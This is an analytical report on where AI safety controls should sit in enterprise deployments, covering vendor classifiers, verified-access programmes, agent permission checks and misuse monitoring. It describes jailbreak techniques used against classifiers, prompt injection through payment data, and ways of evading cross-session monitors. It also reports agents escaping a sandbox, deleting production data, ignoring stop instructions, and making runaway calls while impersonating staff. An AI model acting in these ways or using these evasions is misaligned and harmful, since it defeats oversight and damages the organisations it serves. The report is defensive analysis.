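*Filters that the customer adds* run in its own application, where it can inspect, tune or remove them. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a set of these filters built for small models that run locally. The system checks the incoming request, chooses how to handle it, retrieves supporting documents and checks the answer before release. The deploying organisation sets the rules in a configuration file, and the system logs every decision, including decisions to let something through. The final check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when it no longer received the evidence that earlier stages had gathered.

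The input check also has a list of harmless patterns, and a request that matches one skips the other input tests. Such a list would help a fraud team get its legitimate requests through, but anyone else who learned the listed phrases could use them to skip the same tests. The check on the answer would still apply.

### What the vendors' classifiers achieve and cost

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls its filters "constitutional classifiers" because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports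 that the filters also required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Those classifiers inspected prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across pieces of computer code, or had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Disguises like these also made the model less useful to the attacker. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

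The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheap screen in front that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final version, the screen is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers it already computes while processing text. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

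| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The four rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the final system's advantage over the previous two could easily be chance. Expert attackers outside the paid testing programme also broke the two-stage system on all kinds of test question, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The saving in computing is much more certain. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1% when it is used with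 Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every refused request in a month of real traffic, including harmful ones. An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to the rate in any one department. If fraud teams sent one in every 10,000 requests a vendor receives, a filter that blocked all of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

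Tests of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, show that refusals can be concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a model evaluation company, which let a weaker model answer the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. When Vals AI counted those requests as failures instead, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

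Other vendors also screen traffic in stages. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI's filter against biological misuse as a fast classifier that identifies the topic, followed by a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer. Google uses probes to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the probes needed far less compute than a second language model used as the monitor, but that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

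Screening with a probe takes little compute, but only whoever runs the model can do it, because a probe needs the model's activations. A bank that uses an API never receives those activations, so any filter it adds has to work from the text alone, and a good one may mean paying for a second model.

### Who should set the threshold

Stricter filters miss less harm but refuse more legitimate requests, and these errors affect vendors and customers differently. Strangers may die if a filter lets through instructions for a nerve agent, whereas a bank analyst loses an afternoon if it blocks a legitimate question. A customer left to choose would therefore tend to set the filter too loosely wherever the harm falls on outsiders. A vendor is tempted to set it too strictly, since one scandal can hurt it more than thousands of annoyed analysts.

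Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless requests within a "safety margin" around forbidden content so that they are more certain to catch harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters on its successor, Fable 5.1, cause fewer false refusals than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic still expects them to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Competition limits how cautious a vendor can be, because a customer that meets too many refusals can buy another model.

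The best argument for vendor-side enforcement is the vendor's knowledge of attacks. The vendor can compare attempts across all its customers and test on a scale that few banks could match. People paid to break Anthropic's final system spent some 1,700 hours attacking it. The vendor can also correct a mistake for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that, in the company's testing, cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The drawback of central control is that, until the change in August, even a clinic with harmless questions about lab results had the stricter filter and could do little except accept the weaker model's answer.

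The customer's best argument is that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmful requests and on harmless ones matched to them by topic. The main probes blocked most of the harmless requests at thresholds carried over from earlier data. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. The paper does not estimate how often these errors would occur in real traffic, and its test sets are deliberately hard. But Cunningham and colleagues found a similar result: their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text-based classifiers did.

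A vendor's filters can also protect its commercial interests. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this category. A bank's data scientists have no reason to treat such a block as a safety measure.

The vendor's case seems clearly stronger for weapons capable of mass killing, because very few customers need the blocked material and a mistake could be irreversible. The customer's knowledge should count for much more in fraud or hacking, where thousands of firms ask the same questions as criminals. But the vendor cannot simply take the customer's word, since a fraudster can register a company and call it a security consultancy.

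### Fixed minimums with adjustable limits above them

One compromise is to set a minimum that no customer can remove and let customers adjust the rest. The large vendors and hosts differ in what they let customers adjust. The table describes the arrangements in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's 2025 documentation.

| Company | What the customer can adjust | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
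| Anthropic | Which model retries a blocked request | Classifiers and their thresholds |
| OpenAI | Whether to call the moderation service, and all settings of an open-source guardrails kit | Classifiers on its own model traffic |
| Google (Gemini) | Thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual and dangerous content | Filters against material that endangers children |
| Amazon (Bedrock Guardrails) | Filter strengths, forbidden topics, and whether to use the product | Automated abuse detection |
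| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Severity thresholds | Approval of requests to switch filters off |

OpenAI's guardrails kit runs in the customer's own software, so it is a customer-side filter. Neither the kit nor the moderation service replaces the classifiers that OpenAI applies to its models.

Amazon's settings suit the bank well. Bedrock's "misconduct" category includes defrauding people or institutions. The bank could set that filter high in the app for account holders, who don't need fake bank messages, and low in the fraud team's tool. Microsoft also lets customers set filters below its usual limits, but only with its approval.

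A fixed minimum works best for material with almost no lawful use, such as images of child abuse. It works badly for computer hacking because a minimum strict enough to stop attackers also stops defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Vendors have responded by checking users' identities.

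### Relaxed filters for verified customers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and work on vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. An in-house team has to show evidence of its company's security programme and of its own skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
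- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity and, for an organisation, its registration. It relies on the organisation's word for several security measures, such as background checks on staff, but enforces others itself. For example, a workspace on its platform stays inactive if its access keys do not meet the rules. These precautions matter because relaxed filters make a stolen password more valuable, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse of its models has involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

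Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, attacks that knock services offline, mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

An honest applicant can still be rejected. In October 2026, Anthropic said it considers the risk that a government could compel access, and that it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

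OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. When OpenAI introduced them, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gave access to models with fewer trained refusals. OpenAI now keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members, and only Red reduces refusals on that model. The relaxed mode is off by default, and a customer's administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects. A large contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

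Both programmes sensibly let the vendor judge whether an organisation should have the capability and let the organisation, which knows its staff, decide which of them need it. Both also restrict the relaxed access to internal work unless the vendor separately approves a service for outside clients. Without this restriction, a verified company could resell the access to people the vendor had never checked.

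### When a cloud company sells the model

A vendor's filters can still apply when a customer buys the model through a cloud company. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, the message shown in AWS's documentation cites Anthropic's usage policy, even though AWS runs the service. The customer can add Bedrock Guardrails to make the system stricter, but setting every guardrail to its weakest level will not get a blocked request past Anthropic's classifiers.

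Anthropic can automatically retry a blocked request on another model if the bank uses Anthropic's own API or the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, but on Bedrock the bank's software has to retry the request.

Verified access varies even more. Anthropic's programme normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Bedrock does not yet support this, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. A bank that chose a cloud company to keep its prompts away from the vendor may therefore have to share them to get the relaxed filters. OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock, but the models it lists there are from the GPT-5.6 generation, while its direct customers can also apply to use GPT-6 Cyber.

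### What the fraud team can do

Neither verification programme solves the fraud team's problem. Defense Access might help with malicious software attached to a phishing email. But Anthropic states that its programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and an analyst's question about recruiting students to move stolen money falls outside that area. If a classifier blocks the question, the likely label is "general_harms", which covers policy areas that don't have their own named category.

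That category may be one of the less precise ones. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to discourage people from probing its filters. It limits the charge to categories in which it has measured few false positives. The charge applies to biology but not to "general_harms" or "cyber".

Some refusals may have nothing to do with fraud. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that encoded text, long hexadecimal strings and very complicated instructions can trigger its weapons filters because they resemble attempts to hide a forbidden request. A fraud case file can easily contain device identifiers and transaction codes that look like this. Removing them before the file is added to the prompt is a simple fix that needs nobody's permission.

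For the rest, the bank can give the fraud team its own application, with instructions that explain the team's work, looser settings on any filter the bank controls, and a second model for blocked requests. It could also send the most sensitive questions to an open-weight model on its own server, but it would have to supply all the filters itself. Before choosing, the bank should measure how often each candidate model refuses the team's questions, since none of the vendors' published refusal rates covers fraud work. The team could run a few hundred past questions through each model and record which layer caused each refusal, because a looser filter will not help if the model itself is refusing.

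## Permission checks on what an AI agent may do

Two bank employees each type "Refund the £35 overdraft fee on this account" into the bank's AI agent. One is a customer services supervisor who may refund up to £200, and the other works in marketing and may not issue refunds. A content filter cannot distinguish the requests because the text is identical, and neither can the model unless somebody supplies the employees' roles and refund permissions. That information is in the bank's staff directory, and it can change overnight if the supervisor moves to another department.

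Agents also seem to be worse at acting safely than at writing safely. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite a benchmark in which sixteen popular agents scored 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behavioural safety. No agent scored above 60% overall.

The argument for customer-side permission checks has four premises:

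1. Whether an action is proper depends on who is asking, for whom the agent is acting, and the current state of the account.
2. The customer keeps those facts, and the vendor has them only if the customer passes them on.
3. A check can be relied on only if it has the facts at the moment the action takes effect.
4. An attacker can manipulate the model, so the check has to be outside it.

It follows that the last check on an action should run in the customer's own systems, at the point where the action takes effect.

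The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Many companies rent their staff directory from a cloud company. The bank could give its AI vendor a live connection to its directory and ledger, and the vendor could then run an accurate check. But the bank would still write the rules and correct the records, and it would have to share far more data than the task requires. The third and fourth premises draw on two older ideas in computer science.

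### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which parts of a computer network should perform functions such as error checking. Their main example is sending a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may misread the file, either computer may make a mistake while copying it in memory, the network may lose part of it, or a machine may crash halfway through.

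A network that guaranteed perfect delivery would remove only one of these dangers. To deal with all of them, the program at B can read the finished file back from its own disk and calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. It sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the original file's and restarts the transfer if they differ. With this check, a more reliable network avoids some repeat transfers but does not make the result more correct.

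Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can "completely and correctly" be implemented only with the knowledge of the application at the ends of the network. They give an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where programmers relied on the network to catch errors. The network checked data on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts, but not inside the gateways. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing files with old printouts.

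In the refund example, the bank's payment system is at the end and the vendor's platform is in the middle. Suppose the agent requests a refund, gets no reply and tries again. The vendor's platform processes two requests for £35, and both could be legitimate, because the bank may have wrongly charged the fee twice. Only the bank's ledger shows whether it has returned this fee. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about duplicate messages. A network can delete the extra copy when it delivers a message twice, but if the application sends a request twice, the copies look like separate messages to the network.

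The end-to-end argument allows for partial checks in the middle, which can catch errors early and with little effort. It also assumes that the party at the end wants the function to work. Saltzer and colleagues mention a case where that may not be true, in which a network encrypts all traffic to help stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking data. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors accordingly treats trust as an important criterion for where to put a function. The argument therefore supports leaving refund limits with the bank, but not controls meant to restrain the bank itself.

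### The confused deputy

The second idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

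One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

The compiler acted on two authorities, its own and the user's, and could not indicate which applied to a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because somebody would have had to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare kept adding conditions to its rule for opening files until the rule contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

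Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to supply, so the compiler would not need to check file names.

The bank's agent can easily become a confused deputy. If it has credentials for every account and an account holder persuades it to open someone else's record, the database receives a valid request from the bank's own agent. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), published by the security software vendor Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will multiply such cases "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy. The agent is also easier to misdirect than the compiler, because any text it processes, including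 the reference line of an incoming payment, may contain a prompt injection.

To apply Hardy's solution, the bank's software could give the agent a capability for one account at the start of each conversation. The refund tool would have no field for an account number, so no prompt could make the agent enter the wrong one.

### One refund, six checks

Suppose an account holder asks a bank's AI agent to refund a duplicate £35 fee. The bank's app first verifies the user's identity, and the bank's software sends the result directly to the later checks. If the model passed on the result instead, a user might get through those checks by typing "I am the branch manager".

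The agent also needs its own account, so that the bank can restrict or cancel its access without affecting any employee and can distinguish its refunds from theirs in the records. The agent should not have access to that account's credentials. OpenClaw, an agent system that customers can host themselves, separates a trusted gateway from the environment where the agent's commands run. According to its documentation, most agent software keeps the credentials and the command line in one process, where a hijacked agent could presumably find the credentials.

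The next check is on delegated authority, which is what the agent may do for this particular user. A safe rule is to allow only actions that both the agent and the user may take. An agent that may refund up to £200 therefore cannot refund anything when acting for the marketing employee, who has no permission to issue refunds. The bank's login system can issue a token, a small signed file that names the user, the agent, the action and an expiry time. The model cannot alter the token without invalidating the signature. But the payment system has to check both names, because checking only the agent's would repeat Tymshare's mistake.

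Limits on the tool restrict what the agent can ask for. A refund tool that accepts one fee from one account is much safer than a general payment tool. Limits on the number of requests matter too. *Where the check lives* (2026) cites an incident at Epoch, an AI research organisation, in which 40 agents had an impossible task and instructions never to stop. In three hours they made 36,411 calls to a decoy interface, attempted a database attack and impersonated staff. A cap of a few hundred calls per agent would have stopped them much sooner.

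When a refund needs an employee's approval, the approval screen should take the amount and the account from the bank's records, since a hijacked agent could describe a £2,000 payment as £20. The employee also needs enough time to read the screen. An employee tired from approving 200 routine refunds that day may approve the next one without looking at it.

Finally, the payment system checks the refund against the ledger, the daily total and any approval, which must match the exact amount and account. It should pay the refund and mark the fee as refunded in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.

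| Check | If an attacker manipulates the model | If the vendor's service fails |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity | Holds | Holds |
| Agent's identity | Holds if the credentials are out of the agent's reach | Holds if the bank issues the credentials |
| Delegated authority | Holds if the bank's software attaches the token | Holds if the bank issues the token |
| Limits on the tool | Hold, but the agent can misuse whatever they allow | Hold if the code runs at the bank |
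| Human approval | May fail if the employee relies on the agent's summary | Holds if the bank runs the approval screen |
| Payment system | Holds | Holds |

A vendor's service can fail by going down or by approving actions it should block. If a bank uses only the model's API, an outage stops the agent, but employees can still issue refunds through the payment system the agent uses. If the bank rents the whole agent platform, an outage could also lock it out of the settings it needs to suspend the agent. The bank should therefore be able to cancel the agent's access at the payment system.

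### The checks that vendors run

Vendors build many permission controls into their own products. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the customer's administrators decide which apps and actions an agent can use. Actions that change something require human approval by default, but the agent's author can alter this setting. The overview adds that the data an agent can reach in practice depends partly on permissions in the source systems. If the bank's records system lets the agent's account open everything, an administrator has to make up for that with narrower settings elsewhere.

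OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Customers can write rules that allow further commands. One line of text can contain several commands, so according to OpenAI, Codex splits simple chains into separate commands, tests each against the rules and applies the most restrictive result. This prevents a destructive command from being allowed because it follows a harmless one.

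OpenAI has also added a separate model that reviews some actions before they happen. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. When the main agent requests an action outside its sandbox, a second agent approves or denies it based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely harm. The main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action. After a denial, the reviewer gives its reasons and the main agent can look for a safer method, but repeated denials end the run.

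In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

In tests with artificial attacks, the reviewer denied 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions told the agent to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. When the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. It caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent was merely overeager, for example by weakening a security setting to get its work done. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it never examines what happens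 inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

In September 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to office work with *dots*, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that an action must pass a check called auto-review if it could affect a user's accounts or share information. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. A dot with no assigned task can search the user's apps for useful work, but only with read access. Users can also add their own Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

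OpenAI also previewed specialist dots, which are agents that an employer gives an identity and credentials for a single job. OpenAI has tested them internally on procurement and invoices. Riley reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let customers manage these agents through Microsoft's Agent 365, which would put some of the controls with a third company.

A reviewer like this could help the bank by detecting, for example, that an agent processing a £35 complaint has started to export the customer database. But it has no independent information about who may approve what. If the marketing employee asks for an ordinary refund, nothing in the conversation looks wrong, and a reviewer that gives weight to the user's wishes has a reason to approve it. The bank's own check would deny the refund because the employee's name is not on the list.

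### Moving the permission logic out of the model

A customer can write its limits into the agent's instructions, which is quick and almost free. *Where the check lives* describes a more elaborate version in a trial feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Messages between sessions are labeled as coming from the user or from another session, and one label states that another session cannot grant extra permissions. Other controls in the product block commands, but the labels work only if the model follows them, and an attacker may be manipulating the model.

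The same article reports a test of the alternatives by researchers at Peking University, who built a system called CapScope. Of 75 attacks, 46 succeeded against a conventional list of forbidden operations, and three succeeded against capabilities that software issued outside the text the model processes. The sample is small, so the true success rate against capabilities could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, but that is still far below the 61% for the list. Using capabilities took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 for the list. A delay of nearly three minutes would matter to an account holder waiting in a chat window, but much less when an agent processes invoices overnight.

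Bensalem and colleagues summarise several other systems that enforce rules from outside the model:

- AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that software enforces while the agent runs, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of tests with coding agents.
- Agent-C turns rules about the order of events into logical formulas, and a solver keeps the agent's output consistent with them. Such a rule might require the agent to verify identity before it issues a refund. It achieved perfect compliance in simulated retail and airline tasks.
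- VeriGuard generates a policy in advance, proves mathematically that it meets its requirements, and then applies a lightweight check to each action. Almost no attacks succeeded against it.

An agent can comply fully with a mistaken rule, such as one that sets the refund limit at £2,000 instead of £200.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that a check at a single stage can't be enough, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Software can compare the request with policy before the agent acts, but it can establish whether conditions are right only after consulting the outside world, and some dangers appear only during the action. They therefore divide the checks among three layers. Their main example is a robot in a care home, where the last layer controls properties such as speed and force. A refund has no real equivalent of that layer, so their claim that every agent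 needs exactly three seems too strong. But the bank does need to check at two different times, because it can establish early that the user is allowed to ask for a refund, but only at payment that the fee is still outstanding.

Because each layer covers a different danger, all of them have to work. If they do so with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

$$P(\text{all three work}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

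If three layers each work 99% of the time, all three work at the same time at least 97% of the time. A very good policy check cannot compensate for an out-of-date ledger.

### When the customer gets the settings wrong

The main objection to customer-side checks is that customers configure them badly. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents of this kind useful but "insecure by default", so a customer that does nothing is already exposed. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts two accidents from earlier that year, neither of which required an attacker. A company founder said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with one call to a cloud provider. At Meta, an employee's agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after the employee told it to stop. Both agents evidently had the authority to delete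 data, and instructions were not enough to restrain them.

Experts also make such mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Others switched off the sandbox because constant approval requests annoyed them. A strict rule that interrupts people every few minutes can therefore leave a company less secure than a looser rule they will tolerate.

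Vendors' own boundaries can fail too. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. The model found one and used it to submit a code change to a public GitHub repository.

If someone mistakenly leaves an agent's sandbox connected to the internet, the agent can reach outside it without exploiting a weakness. Before the agent starts, the customer should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. The customer should repeat this test after every network change. The enforcing software should also "fail closed", meaning it blocks an action whenever it cannot complete a check.

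Correct settings may still not be enough. OpenAI concludes that approving actions one at a time is no longer sufficient for agents that run for hours or days, and that someone has to follow the whole course of the work. For the persistent agents it runs itself, OpenAI uses sandboxes, automatic review, separate agent identities and detailed activity records.

These failures are a good reason not to depend on a single boundary, whoever runs it, but a weaker reason to hand the bank's permission checks to the vendor, which can also make configuration errors and does not know which employee may approve £200. The vendor can help most by setting safe defaults. An agent that ships with no network access and requires human approval for every change is safe until someone loosens the settings, and the administrator has to make each exception deliberately.

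Network access needs stricter controls than refunds because mistakes can harm outsiders. The bank loses its own money if it sets its refund limit too high, but if it leaves an agent's sandbox open to the internet, a hijacked agent could attack another company's systems. A vendor that hosts the sandbox should therefore enforce its own limit on outgoing connections, and let the customer add named destinations but not remove the limit.

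## Monitoring for misuse and custody of the logs

Suppose a thief steals an access key from one of the bank's software engineers and uses the bank's AI model to prepare a break-in at another company. Each question resembles an engineer's normal work, so the refusal logic doesn't block it. The thief never asks for a refund or an account record, so the permission checks don't apply. Someone who read a month of these questions together might see what the thief was doing, but only if the logs still existed. The bank would rather its vendor did not keep them, because they also contain account records, legal advice and unreleased plans.

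### Why checking one request at a time can miss misuse

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an honest researcher, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

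Repetition can itself be evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single failed variation looks like a clumsy question. Attackers can also divide the work among several AI agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

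Bayes' rule shows how weak signals like these add up. The *odds* of misuse are the probability that it is happening divided by the probability that it is not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence would be under misuse divided by how probable it would be otherwise. If $n$ independent sessions all have the same ratio $r$, then

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ sessions} = \text{prior odds} \times r^{n}.$$

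Suppose the prior odds of misuse on an account are about 1 in 100,000, and each of its sessions looks slightly unusual in a way that is 1.5 times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use.

| Sessions | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 99% |

A filter that flagged single sessions on evidence this weak would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. After thirty sessions, an investigation is clearly worthwhile, although one in three accounts with such a record would still belong to an honest user.

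The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, so that one odd session on an honest account does not make the next any likelier. This assumption often fails, because someone with an unusual job can produce odd sessions every day. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a security tester whose sessions look exactly like an attacker's. Testers then outnumber attackers by a hundred to one, and the probability that such an account is being misused cannot rise above about 1%, however many sessions the monitor analyses. The same problem arises with the bank's fraud analysts. Their job titles, which the bank has on file and the vendor does not, would clear them.

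The monitor also has to link related sessions. If a thief spreads the thirty sessions evenly over three stolen keys, each key has only ten, and the probability for each key stays at about 0.06%. The thief can also slow down. At one session every three days instead of one a day, a 30-day window contains ten sessions rather than thirty.

In this simplified example, the monitor could keep one running score per account and store none of the text. Real detection may need more than that. Houze's two conversations are suspicious because of how they fit together, which separate scores might not capture. A score also gives an investigator nothing to read, and a vendor that learns of a new attack technique can look for earlier uses of it only in text that somebody has kept. Whether it stores scores or text, the monitor has to keep something. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports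 the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information over that time.

### What the vendor and the customer can each see

A vendor handles prompts from many customers, so it can recognise an attack technique at one bank that it has already seen at another, but it usually can't see what happened after the model answered. The bank sees fewer attacks but knows far more about its own business, including logins, working hours and the ledger. In the earlier example of three hundred £49 refunds over one weekend, the vendor might see only three hundred polite complaints about fees, whereas the bank's payment records would show the money going to new accounts.

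In the case of the stolen key, each company has evidence the other lacks. The vendor may notice that the questions resemble known attacks, and the bank may notice that the engineer is on holiday, so both should monitor. Nobody seriously disputes the bank's right to watch its own systems. The argument in 2026 was whether vendors could monitor for misuse without keeping their customers' text.

### The 30-day rule and the customers' objections

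Many regulated customers had negotiated zero data retention, a vendor's commitment not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The vendor's filters still inspected each request as it came in.

Zero data retention also has gaps. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the commitment covers only requests made through the organisation's own account. It does not cover a bank engineer's requests from a personal account, though an administrator can block such logins.

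On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* attributes the change to misuse that can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic would now keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Its staff could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log would record each access.

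The rule applied on every cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stored the retained data in their own environments, while Anthropic held it for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that the right to retain and review data "supersedes" any earlier promise of zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called this a huge adjustment for enterprises, some of which had negotiated those promises. The rule did not affect existing work, so a bank could keep zero retention on older models and turn on retention for the new ones in a single workspace (a separate area of its account). Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that turning on retention affects only later requests from that workspace.

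Even so, many regulated companies could not easily accept the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that when a customer lets another company hold sensitive data, it has to notify its own clients, change contracts and meet internal storage rules. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on unpublished puzzles, would not run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

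In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed *Private Safety Processing*, a system for detecting misuse across conversations while keeping zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

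On 1 September, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which lets customers store the logs themselves. More than 100 customers had contributed to the design. Eight members of a security group that includes the largest US banks had worked on it for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. So OpenAI's preview probably didn't cause the change, though it may have affected the timing.

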